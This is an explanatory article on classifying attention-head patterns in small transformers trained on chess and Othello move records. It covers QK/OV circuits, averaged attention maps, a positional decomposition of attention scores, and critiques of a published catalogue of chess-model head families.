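# Classifying attention-head patterns in small transformers

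## How an attention head works and what its averaged map records

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a board game. Its attention heads carry information between tokens. At each token, a head takes a weighted sum of information from that token and earlier ones. In small transformers, the weights often follow a visible rule. For example, one head puts nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another spreads its weight over one player's moves. Researchers average a head's weights over many inputs to make these rules easier to see, then sort the heads into pattern families, which are named groups whose weights share a visible regularity. Much of this work uses two small models, one trained on records of chess games and the other on records of Othello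 games.

### Inside a transformer

Both are decoder-only transformers, which learn to predict the next token from the tokens so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a description of such models that much later work on attention heads uses. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads, working in parallel, each add an output; then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, reads the new total and adds an output of its own:

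stream after heads = stream + sum of the head outputs

stream after layer = stream after heads + MLP(stream after heads)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction. The MLP works within one position. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, only attention layers move information between positions, so a model can combine information from several moves of a game only through its heads.

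A head has four weight matrices: Q for queries, K for keys, V for values and O for output. Here, xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. The head works as follows.

1. At every position it computes a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. These vectors are much shorter than the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers long.
2. For each pair of positions it computes a score, s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ, the dot product of a query and a key. Position i is the query position, the token that is gathering information; position j is the key position, the token it gathers from. (GPT-style models also divide the score by a constant, which changes nothing below.)
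3. The causal mask removes every score with j greater than i, so no token can draw on later ones.
4. The softmax function turns the surviving scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one: A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) ÷ [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)].
5. The head adds up the values with these weights, rᵢ = A(i, 1)v₁ + … + A(i, i)vᵢ, and adds the vector Orᵢ to the stream at position i.

The table of weights A is the head's attention map for that input, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position.

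In a toy example, a head processes the first three tokens of a chess game, e2, e4 and e7, and its queries and keys have two numbers each. The keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the second query is (1.1, 0), and the third is (0, 1.1). In row three the scores are 0, 1.1 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, about 3, and 1, which add up to about 5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Row two has scores of 1.1 and 0, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Row one has only one key left after the mask, so its weight is 1 whatever the score.

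| Query position | Key: e2 | Key: e4 | Key: e7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2 | 1.00 | masked | masked |
| e4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | masked |
| e7 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the three values were the single numbers 1, 5 and 0, the weighted sum at e7 would be 0.2 + 3.0 + 0 = 3.2, nearly all of it from e4. The offset is the number of tokens from the key position forward to the query position. Most of the weight in rows two and three is at offset 1, so the toy head is a previous-token head.

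Because each row adds up to one, a large weight can come from a high score at that token or from low scores everywhere else, and the map looks the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which breaks individual scores into parts, because explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. The fixed sum also makes rows hard to compare. A head that weights all available tokens equally gives each one 0.5 in row two and 0.05 in row twenty, so the top-left corner of any map looks dark regardless of the head.

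### Where a head attends and what it copies

The query and key matrices affect a head's attention scores, and therefore its output, only through their product. The value and output matrices also act only as a product. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into two circuits. The QK circuit, made up of the query and key weights, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, made up of the value and output weights, determines what the head copies from those positions.

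"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" illustrates the split between the QK and OV circuits in models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at". The OV circuit uses "keep" to raise the probability of "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word the head attends from. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", even though neither is a normal English phrase.

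An attention map records only the output of the QK circuit. Two heads with identical maps can copy different information, and a head can attend strongly to a token while its OV circuit writes almost nothing to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use this separation when they describe running a model twice, first to collect the attention maps and then with those maps frozen. In their one-layer models, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Experiments that replace a head's map with another rely on the same separation.

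In deeper layers, the residual stream at a position holds more than the token there. By layer six, for example, e4's position also holds whatever the heads and MLPs of the previous five layers have added, some of it from other positions. The weight in e4's column measures how much the head attends to that position, but doesn't show what information the position holds.

### The averaged map

One map describes one input. To find what a head does in general, researchers take n inputs of equal length, compute the head's map for each, and average entry by entry:

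Ā(i, j) = [A₁(i, j) + A₂(i, j) + … + Aₙ(i, j)] ÷ n

The result is the averaged map, whose rows still add up to one because every row averaged into them does. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) ran a chess model on 1,000 games, kept the first 20 tokens of each game, and obtained one 20 × 20 averaged map for each of the model's 144 heads.

The formula adds up whatever is at position j in each input, so the result is meaningful only if position j has the same role every time. It rarely does in free text, where the seventh token may be a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next. Even the same words can take up different numbers of tokens. Elhage and colleagues note that a tokenizer may keep "Ralph" whole when a space precedes it but split it into "R" and "alph" when none does, which shifts every later token by one. Averaging such maps position by position blurs anything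 that depends on content and leaves mainly what depends on position. Positions are far more consistent in game records. In the chess model's input, the fifth token is always the start square of White's second move. A pawn promotion can shift later tokens because the notation adds a symbol for the new piece, and Davis and Sukthankar said they cut their games short partly to avoid promotions.

Alignment makes the average map well defined, but the average may still not resemble the map from any one game. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a chess transformer that reads a board instead of a list of moves, so each row and column of its attention maps represents a fixed square. Its developers computed maps for 30,000 board positions from online blitz games. The part of the attention that comes from queries and keys varied substantially between board positions, even though each entry always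 referred to the same pair of squares.

### The chess model and the Othello model

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) built the chess model that Davis and Sukthankar later examined, and described it in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. It has the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers of 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Toshniwal and colleagues trained the weights from scratch on up to 200,000 games. They wrote each move as a start square followed by an end square and made each square a token, so the moves e2e4, e7e5 and g1f3 become the six tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1 and f3. At first they put a separator between moves, but they dropped it when the model did just as well without it.

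Each move takes two tokens, so one move by each side takes four. Counting back from the start square of a White move, the start square of Black's last move is at offset 2 and that of White's previous move is at offset 4. The 20 tokens in Davis and Sukthankar's maps therefore cover ten moves, five by each player. Their pattern families, which include checkerboards and columns, have to be interpreted with this four-token cycle in mind.

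The model receives a record of the moves but no board, and it seems to need the whole record. Toshniwal and colleagues found that performance dropped when they replaced full attention with approximations that need less computation. A chess player, by contrast, can usually choose a legal move from the current board alone.

Othello is a simpler game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A legal move must trap one or more opposing discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row holds a black disc, two white discs and an empty tile, in that order, Black can play on the empty tile and turn both white discs black. A player without a legal move must pass, and the game ends when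 neither player can move.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. The model has 8 layers of 8 heads and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each move is a single token, and the vocabulary is the 60 tiles where a player can place a disc. The best-known version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so the games reflect the rules of Othello but no strategy. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

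Each move is one token, so the two players' moves normally alternate. In Li and colleagues' account, Black moves first and so has the odd positions, while White has the even ones. But the vocabulary has no token for a pass. When White has to pass, two Black moves appear in a row, and from then on Black has the even positions. Describing a head by odd and even moves is therefore exact only until a game's first pass.

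The heads have a lot to compute because discs flip. A token identifies the tile where a disc was placed, and the token's position in the sequence usually identifies the player, but the disc's colour ten moves later depends on what both players have done since. To test whether Othello-GPT tracks these changes, Li and colleagues trained classifiers called probes to read the state of each tile from the model's internal vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies a vector by a matrix and picks the highest-scoring of three labels. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes on the trained model were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while a small nonlinear network reached an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form.

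*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the probe linear but changed its labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, compared with 61.8% for guessing the likeliest state of each tile at each point of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reported almost the same figures for a separately trained 8-layer model, where accuracy with the new labels was 90.8% after the first layer and 99.5% by the sixth. The old labels failed because the model predicts moves for both players, so the direction in the residual stream that stands for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe for black has to use one direction for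 all moves, and over a whole game the two meanings cancel.

A probe can pick up a by-product that the model never uses, a risk Nanda discusses in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested for this by editing the residual stream. In 1,000 test cases, they pushed the stream along the probe's directions to flip one tile, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The unedited model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors per case against that board, and the edit reduced this to 0.10. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on the board the probe reads. It doesn't show how the board gets into the stream, but one clue is that some heads attend only to one player's moves.

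### Why researchers sort heads

The Othello model has 64 heads and the chess model 144, far too many to take apart one by one at the start. A model must begin assembling a board from a list of moves in its heads, but the details of that process have been slow to emerge. Mei, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, described the mechanisms as unknown before proposing one for a chess model. Sorting the heads narrows the search. If twenty heads follow the opponent's moves, a researcher can study two or three of them closely and check whether the rest behave alike. A label also helps the researcher decide what to test, usually by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a model to see what depends on it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites two more specific findings,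 that some heads in the chess network Leela specialise in particular pieces, and, from an ablation study, that one head in a small Maia-3 model seems to suppress aimless knight moves. A label from an averaged map is a much weaker claim, a first guess at a head's job based only on the QK side. Even labels with stronger evidence may not apply to other text. Kamath and colleagues name heads for their role on the prompt under study, and they expect the same heads to have other roles on other text.

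## Patterns that position alone can produce

Some heads have nearly the same attention map on every input. Their scores depend on token position and hardly at all on token identity, so the averaged map describes these heads well.

### Splitting the score into four parts

GPT-2, whose architecture the chess model shares, starts by adding two learned vectors at each position, one for the token and one for the position itself. Othello-GPT does the same. The sum is xᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ, where c stands for content and p for position. Substituting this sum into the score Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ and multiplying out gives four terms:

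s(i, j) = Qcᵢ · Kcⱼ + Qcᵢ · Kpⱼ + Qpᵢ · Kcⱼ + Qpᵢ · Kpⱼ

In the names of these terms, the first word refers to the query and the second to the key.

| Term | What it depends on | A chess head it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Content-content | Both tokens | f3 attends to earlier appearances of f3 |
| Content-position | The query's token and the key's position | e4 attends to the first token, d4 to the third |
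| Position-content | The query's position and the key's token | The tenth token attends to any earlier e4 |
| Position-position | Both positions | The tenth token attends to the ninth |

*DeBERTa* (2020) built this split into a language model. The model keeps content and position in separate vectors and uses relative distances instead of absolute positions. It adds up the first three terms and leaves out the position-position term.

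The last term produces fixed maps. If the other three terms are zero, the score is Qpᵢ · Kpⱼ, which does not depend on the tokens. Every input then has the same scores and, after the softmax, the same attention weights.

A head's scores usually depend partly on content, so its map will vary a little. If the three content terms together vary by at most r across a row, each weight in that row stays within a factor of eʳ of its position-only value. With r = 0.1, no weight changes by more than about 11%. In a sharply peaked head, content can vary much more with little effect on the pattern. For example, if position gives one key's score a lead of 10 over all the others and content cuts that lead to 7, the key still has about 95% of the weight in a row of 60 tokens.

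An attention map can depend on the input's tokens even when the keys carry no content. If Kcⱼ is the same for every token, the content-content and position-content terms are constant across each row, and the softmax cancels them. The content-position term remains, and it depends on the query's token. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a model on a task with this structure. Each number in the input is an instruction to go back that many tokens, and the model has to follow the instructions until it reaches a letter. Some heads learned to use the number at the query position as an offset, so that a 2 attends two tokens back. These heads select keys purely by position, but their maps change whenever the numbers change.

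The four-part split is exact only in simple cases. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each head uses it, and earlier layers' outputs can mix content with position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) applies an approximate split to the keys of first-layer heads. Because exponentials turn sums into products, the weight on each key under this split is proportional to a positional kernel times a content factor. The kernel is the row of weights the head would have if the keys had no content, though it can still depend on the query's token. The first-layer heads had three types of kernel: local ones that favour nearby positions, slowly decaying ones that spread attention broadly, and nearly uniform ones.

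### A compact form for positional maps

The position-position term can assign a separate score to every pair of positions, which makes 210 scores for a 20-token map. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, needed a smaller description because they wanted to replace heads' attention with stored averages during training. They used two lists of numbers:

A(i, j) is proportional to exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)), for j ≤ i

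The first list, α, holds a preference for each absolute key position, and the second, ρ, holds a preference for each offset. Each row is then divided by its total so that its weights add up to one. This form describes a 20-token map with 40 numbers, and a 60-token map with 120 instead of 1,830. Several common pattern families are simple to describe in these terms.

| Pattern family | α | ρ |
|---|---|---|
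| First-token | High at position 1, flat elsewhere | Flat |
| Previous-token | Flat | High at offset 1, flat elsewhere |
| Fixed offset | Flat | High at that offset, flat elsewhere |
| Alternating moves | Flat | High at every second offset |
| All earlier tokens | Flat | Flat |

A fixed preference has less effect in longer rows. If α is 5 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is flat, the first token's weight in row i is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + i − 1), which is 0.89 in row 20 and 0.72 in row 60. The weight a previous-token head with ρ = 5 at offset 1 gives to the previous token falls in the same way.

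For an alternating head, let ρ be 2 at even offsets and 0 at odd ones, with α flat. The sixth token has six keys available, including its own:

| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ρ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| exp ρ | 1 | 7.39 | 1 | 7.39 | 1 | 7.39 |
| Weight | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The exponentials add up to 25.17, so each key at an even offset gets a weight of about 0.29 and each key at an odd offset gets about 0.04. In total, 88% of the attention goes to even offsets. In row seven the favoured keys are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the full map looks like a checkerboard. In an Othello game without passes, even offsets hold the moves of the player who has just moved, and odd offsets hold the moves of the player about to move.

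If α is instead high at odd positions and ρ is flat, every row favours the same columns, so the head attends to Black's moves regardless of who has just played. Together, the two lists can produce any pattern that depends only on whether the query and key positions are odd or even. Let a be the extra α at odd positions and r the extra ρ at odd offsets. Odd keys then score a + r higher than even keys in even rows and a − r higher in odd rows, and a and r can be chosen to give any pair of differences. The compact form therefore loses none of these patterns when each Othello move is one token.

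Different pairs of lists can produce the same map. Adding a constant to either list leaves the map unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. A linear slope can also be moved from one list to the other. Suppose ρ falls by 0.1 with each step back and α is flat. The score is −0.1(i − j), or 0.1j − 0.1i, and the softmax cancels the second term because it is constant across row i. A flat ρ with an α that rises by 0.1 per position therefore gives the same map, so a steady preference for recent tokens is equivalent to a steady preference for late positions.

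To fit the lists to an averaged map, Li, Tai and colleagues needed only the map's column totals and diagonal totals, both of which the best-fitting map reproduces. They accepted a fit if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two maps, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged at most 0.2 nats per row. In a language model halfway through training, with 12 layers of 12 heads like the chess model, 118 of the 144 heads passed. A head that passes can still have some weight in the wrong place, though on average no more than about 32%. Because the fit describes only the averaged map, a head can also pass even if its maps on individual inputs vary a great deal.

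### Where the compact form fails

Because each chess move takes two tokens, White's tokens are at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6, and Black's are at 3, 4, 7 and 8. A head that attends to all tokens from the same side as the query would attend to offsets 0, 3 and 4 from position 7, the start square of a Black move, and to offsets 0, 1, 4 and 5 from position 8, the end square of that move. Offset 3 therefore leads to a Black token from position 7 but a White token from position 8, and ρ has only one value for that offset.

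Adjusting α can't fix this. Suppose every same-side key's score is higher than every opposing key's by h. The table lists how the score must change between neighbouring keys in four cases.

| Query position | Keys compared | Offsets | Required change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (White) | 2 to 3 | 4 to 3 | −h |
| 7 (Black) | 3 to 4 | 4 to 3 | 0 |
| 7 (Black) | 2 to 3 | 5 to 4 | +h |
| 8 (Black) | 3 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 0 |

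In the compact form, each change is a step in α plus a step in ρ. The top two rows of the table have the same step in ρ, so it cancels when we subtract one row from the other. The subtraction shows that the step in α from key 2 to key 3 must be h smaller than the step from key 3 to key 4. The bottom two rows also share a step in ρ, and subtracting them shows that the step in α from key 2 to key 3 must be h larger than the step from key 3 to key 4. Both can hold only if h = 0, which means the head has no preference for either side.

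For a head that attends only to its own side, evenly across all of that side's tokens, the closest compact map in long rows puts about a quarter of its attention on the opponent. The map's error is about 0.35 nats per row, so the head would fail the 0.2-nat test. Compact maps fit poorly when the favoured keys change with the query's place in the four-token cycle. If a head attends to White's tokens from every query position, α alone can describe it.

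The full position-position term can produce this pattern with only one number per position, +1 for White and −1 for Black. If the score is h/2 times the product of the query's number and the key's number, same-side keys score h higher than opposite-side keys. A failed fit therefore doesn't show that a head uses content.

### One map, many mechanisms

Inferring the weights from an attention map is harder, because many different weights give the same map. Some of the differences are trivial. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the scores unchanged. More generally, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) note in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* that any invertible matrix M gives an equivalent head with query weights M⁻¹Q and key weights MᵀK. These heads all have the same QK circuit.

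Heads can also have the same map for different reasons. For example, two Othello heads may both have maps that alternate between the players. One may do this because its position-position term favours even offsets. The other may use its content-content term to match marks that an earlier layer added to each token to show which player made the move. Their maps can be identical in every game without a pass, but after a pass the first head continues to alternate by position while the second follows the player.

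Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, found a similar ambiguity in the theory of larger language models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers, called channels, in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, and each channel rotates at its own speed. Position then affects the score only through the offset between query and key. If one channel dominates and rotates by an angle θ per token, the score rises and falls as a cosine of the offset, and the map can have parallel diagonals 2π/θ tokens apart.

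Yang and colleagues tested this on a Qwen head with a single diagonal. The dominant channel in its keys rotated so slowly that, by their calculation, it would take over two million tokens to repeat. When they moved the large values to faster channels, parallel diagonals appeared. But regular spacing can also come mainly from the data when the queries and keys themselves repeat, as they may in code or data records with similar lines. A chess record has a four-token cycle of players and square types, so a stripe at every fourth offset could come from either the position vectors or the moves.

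Changing the inputs can help separate these explanations. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional on an input if shuffling the vectors at the key positions leaves its scores in place, and symbolic if the scores move with the vectors. They proved that a head can be both only if its attention to the earlier tokens is uniform, so this test can't distinguish position from content for a head with uniform attention.

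The test needs adapting for the chess and Othello models. It assumes that position enters separately from the token vectors, as in RoPE. GPT-2-style models add position to the vectors, so shuffling whole vectors would also move the positions and make even a previous-token head appear symbolic. A researcher would have to shuffle only the content parts. Shuffling the moves in the input is no substitute, since it usually produces an illegal game.

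### How heads learn positional patterns

Yüksel and colleagues studied how heads come to have different positional patterns. They generated sequences in which each token depended on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four, with influence decreasing from the nearest group to the farthest. In the compact form, each ideal head has a flat α and a ρ that is high at offsets 1–4, 5–8 or 9–12. The team then trained a one-layer transformer with three heads.

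The three heads attended uniformly before training, and by step 60 all of them attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300 one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

One explanation comes from an analysis of a simpler regression problem in which each group is a single position and attention depends only on position. Heads that start nearly identical receive nearly identical updates, so they move together towards the most influential position. Small initial differences can grow until one head separates from the others and moves towards the next position. While it still attends partly to the old position, it adds unwanted output, and the value weights of the remaining heads shift to cancel it. In experiments where all the heads' attention weights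 started at exactly zero, the heads never separated and the model learned only one pattern.

The data also affected how many patterns the heads learned. With smaller training sets, the model went through fewer stages, and with 600 samples it gave the farthest group very little weight. When all three groups had equal influence, the heads learned one pattern first and the other two together.

These results suggest that several heads in a trained model may share a map because they never left the pattern they all learned first. They also suggest that chance differences at the start of training decide which head takes which pattern, so heads with the same number in two separately trained models may have different patterns. But the proofs cover a simplified single layer, while Othello-GPT has eight layers with MLPs between them.

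In the number task of Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, a 12-layer model with one head per layer learned in stages. It first solved problems with one jump, then those with two, three and four, as positional heads emerged in more layers. In a matching task where each jump depended on letters instead of distances, the model learned all four jump counts at nearly the same time. The letter model also stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the number model barely worked beyond its training lengths.

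## Chess models: averaged maps sorted by eye

Davis and Sukthankar presented their catalogue of the chess model's heads at a conference in Seattle in August 2024. They used Toshniwal and colleagues' trained model unchanged and took their 1,000 games from the public database of the chess website Lichess. After making an averaged map for each of the 144 heads, they looked through the maps and named the shapes they saw. They describe no score or threshold for deciding whether a head belonged to a family, so someone else sorting the same maps could get different counts.

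### Eight patterns

The chess model predicts the next token at each position, so it predicts a move's start square at the last token of the opponent's move and the end square one token later. Davis and Sukthankar mostly describe their patterns by the square the model is predicting. In a game that opens e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5, the model predicts f1 at position 8, where the token is c6, and b5 at position 9, where the token is f1. The table shows where a head would attend in those two rows if it fitted its description perfectly.

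| Pattern | Heads | Row 8, predicting f1 | Row 9, predicting b5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | Earlier start squares (e2, e7, g1, b8) | Earlier end squares (e4, e5, f3, c6) |
| Big Checkers | 20 | One player's moves (e2, e4, g1, f3 for White) | The same player's moves |
| Columns | 7 | Earlier end squares, or earlier start squares | The same kind of square |
| Window Pane | 7 | All tokens about equally | White's earlier end squares (e4, f3) |
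| Waffle | 1 | Both players' earlier end squares (e4, e5, f3, c6) | The start square of this move (f1) |
| Backslash | 2 | The start square of White's last move (g1) | The end square of White's last move (f3) |

A Checkers map looks like a small chessboard because the favoured columns switch with every row. Davis and Sukthankar report that these heads typically attend to the full history of moves, with no apparent limit. The maps can show this for only 20 tokens, so a head that ignored everything more than 30 tokens back would have the same map as a head with no limit. Davis and Sukthankar also report that the model can regularly play thirty full moves, or 120 tokens, before it suggests an illegal one.

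Big Checkers, by far the largest family, has the same design with larger blocks, each covering a complete move. Shifting the grid sideways by two tokens changes whose moves the head follows. Even this pattern can be produced from token position alone, without information about which squares the players used, though not always in the compact form with α and ρ.

A Columns head attends to either start squares or end squares, whatever the model is predicting, which gives vertical stripes. Window Pane heads have two modes. In Davis and Sukthankar's example, the head attends only to White's end squares when the model is predicting a White end square, and spreads its attention about equally the rest of the time. The model predicts White end squares at positions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, but position 1 has no earlier end square to attend to, so the description depends on four of the 20 rows.

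The Waffle pattern appeared in one head, the fifth in layer 3. Davis and Sukthankar say it attends to the "previous source tile" when predicting an end square, citing a strong diagonal in the map. In the table, this phrase is interpreted as the square the piece is leaving, which is the query token itself. The two Backslash heads are in layer 1 and attend four tokens back, to the same part of the player's previous move.

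Which player's move is four tokens back depends on where the count starts. In row 8, the current token is c6 and the model is predicting f1. Four tokens before f1 is g1, from White's previous move, while four tokens before c6 is e5, from Black's. Big Checkers has the same problem, because at the last token of every move "the current player's history" could mean the history of the player who just moved or of the player about to move.

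The other two labels are looser. Three heads in the final layer are Amorphous, with diffuse attention across the map. "Polysemetic" heads combine patterns. The word is Davis and Sukthankar's spelling of "polysemantic", which describes a unit with several roles. Their example, the twelfth head in layer 4, looks like both Big Checkers and Backslash.

### What the counts cover

The four main families contain 37 heads, about a quarter of the total. The Waffle head, the two Backslash heads, the three Amorphous heads and the one Polysemetic example bring the count to at most 44, which leaves at least 100 heads with no published label of their own. Davis and Sukthankar say that many heads combine several patterns, but they don't say how many, so the unlabeled heads may include both mixtures and heads with no pattern.

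Some heads may also have patterns too faint to see. Davis and Sukthankar drew their maps on a scale from white at 0 to black at 1. By row 20, a Checkers head favours ten tokens, so even a perfect one gives each a weight of only 0.1. If a head weights ten tokens twice as heavily as the other ten, the weights are 0.067 and 0.033, and the two greys are hard to tell apart on that scale. Sorting by eye therefore favours heads that concentrate on one or two tokens.

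The main families are unevenly distributed across the layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in a main family | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first seven layers have 32 of the 37 heads, and these 32 make up 38% of all heads in those layers. In the last five layers the share is 8%. The table also shows that the counts depend on how Davis and Sukthankar drew the boundaries. They call Backslash a special case of Checkers, but layer 1 has two Backslash heads and only one head in a main family, so at least one of the two Backslash heads is missing from the Checkers count.

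Davis and Sukthankar connected this distribution to a second experiment, in which they applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. They compared these predictions with the model's real output, and by layer 9 the median cosine similarity was already 92%. They concluded that the early layers, where the patterns are common, also contribute most to choosing a move, and that the structured heads and move selection interact significantly.

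The two findings are consistent, but the link between them is weak because each of those layers also has an MLP and several unlabeled heads, and the comparison measures the combined result of everything up to that point. Davis and Sukthankar found that the model's eventual first choice typically emerges only in the last three layers, which together have one patterned head. They call the function of the last five layers inconclusive and suggest it may involve long-term strategy.

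### Other explanations for the same maps

Davis and Sukthankar take the diffuse maps in the final layer as a sign that those heads probably depend heavily on the state of the game. This is possible, but an averaged map can't establish it. Suppose that in row 20, one head puts all its weight on a single token in each game, and each of the 20 tokens gets that weight equally often across games. Another head spreads its weight evenly over the 20 tokens in every game. Both average 0.05 per token in that row, but only the first depends on the game. Maps from a few individual games would distinguish the two cases.

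The averaged maps of polysemantic heads are ambiguous in a similar way. The example head in layer 4 may combine Big Checkers and Backslash in every game, or it may use one pattern in some games and the other in the rest. Its averaged map reflects what it does in individual games only in the first case.

A more serious problem is that human openings repeat. *Chessformer* tested Maia-3 on positions that exclude the first ten moves of each game, because models can easily memorise them. Davis and Sukthankar used only the opening. They removed duplicate games, but different games can still begin with the same five moves on each side. If most games have e4 at position 2, a head that attends to e4 and a head that attends to position 2 will have much the same averaged map.

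Openings use similar areas of the board even when the exact moves differ. In the example above, every start square (e2, e7, g1, b8, f1) is on the two ranks nearest its player, and every end square (e4, e5, f3, c6, b5) is on the four middle ranks. A head that attended to the middle of the board would have a Columns map even if it had no information about token order. Every token except b5 is also on the moving player's half of the board, so a head that linked squares on the same half would look much like a Big Checkers head.

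Maps from later in the game would help separate these explanations. By then pieces often start from the middle of the board and cross into the other half, while the order of start and end squares stays the same. Davis and Sukthankar stopped early partly to avoid promotions, but researchers could leave out the games that contain them. Later maps could also reveal heads that change during a game. *Chessformer* describes one such head in a chess network built for playing strength. The head's positional component covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

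Davis and Sukthankar didn't remove or alter any head, so their study can't show whether the model needs the Big Checkers heads to predict legal moves. It also gives no direct evidence of what those heads copy. The labels describe average attention in openings well, but the study's claims about how the heads guide move selection are hypotheses.

No replication of the catalogue seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later work on similar models, including Mei's proposal, has used other methods. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) used probes to edit the hidden state of a chess transformer.

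### Leela's piece-movement heads

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, June 2024) found very different families in the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The network's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each contains information about the piece on it. There is no move order and no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other.

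The network has 360 heads, 24 in each of its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in randomly chosen positions and found heads that attend mainly to squares a particular piece could reach. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These 78 heads are just over a fifth of the total and are spread fairly evenly across the layers, unlike the patterned heads in the move-sequence model.

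The network's design may have encouraged these patterns. Its input for each square includes 64 yes-or-no values marking the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. A small additional network adjusts the attention scores using information from the whole board. But the 64 values don't identify the type of piece, so the network still had to learn to separate knight moves from bishop moves.

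Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found similar heads in a larger model that handles position differently, by learning vectors for each pair of squares. They say that most of their heads follow the movement of one type of piece, and keep that pattern even when no piece of that type is left on the board. This supports Jenner and colleagues' families of heads, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because Monroe and Chalmers also trained the earlier series of models that Jenner and colleagues drew on. The difference between "most" and Jenner and colleagues' figure of a fifth may come from the models, or from how generously each team applied the labels. Monroe and Chalmers included king moves and gave no counts.

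Monroe and Chalmers also found heads with other roles. One always attends to the opponent's queen, one attends about equally to all the opponent's pieces, and another attends to pieces that can move to the query square. Heads of this last type appeared in models of different sizes, but only in the second half of the layers. They suggest that these heads rely on information about piece movement gathered earlier.

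A label such as "knight head" probably describes the geometric part of a head's attention scores better than the part from queries and keys, because the geometric part is more consistent from board to board. *Chessformer* reports the two parts separately for Maia-3, which also uses squares as tokens. For the same head and query square, the average correlation between different boards was 0.770 for the geometric part and 0.230 for the part from queries and keys.

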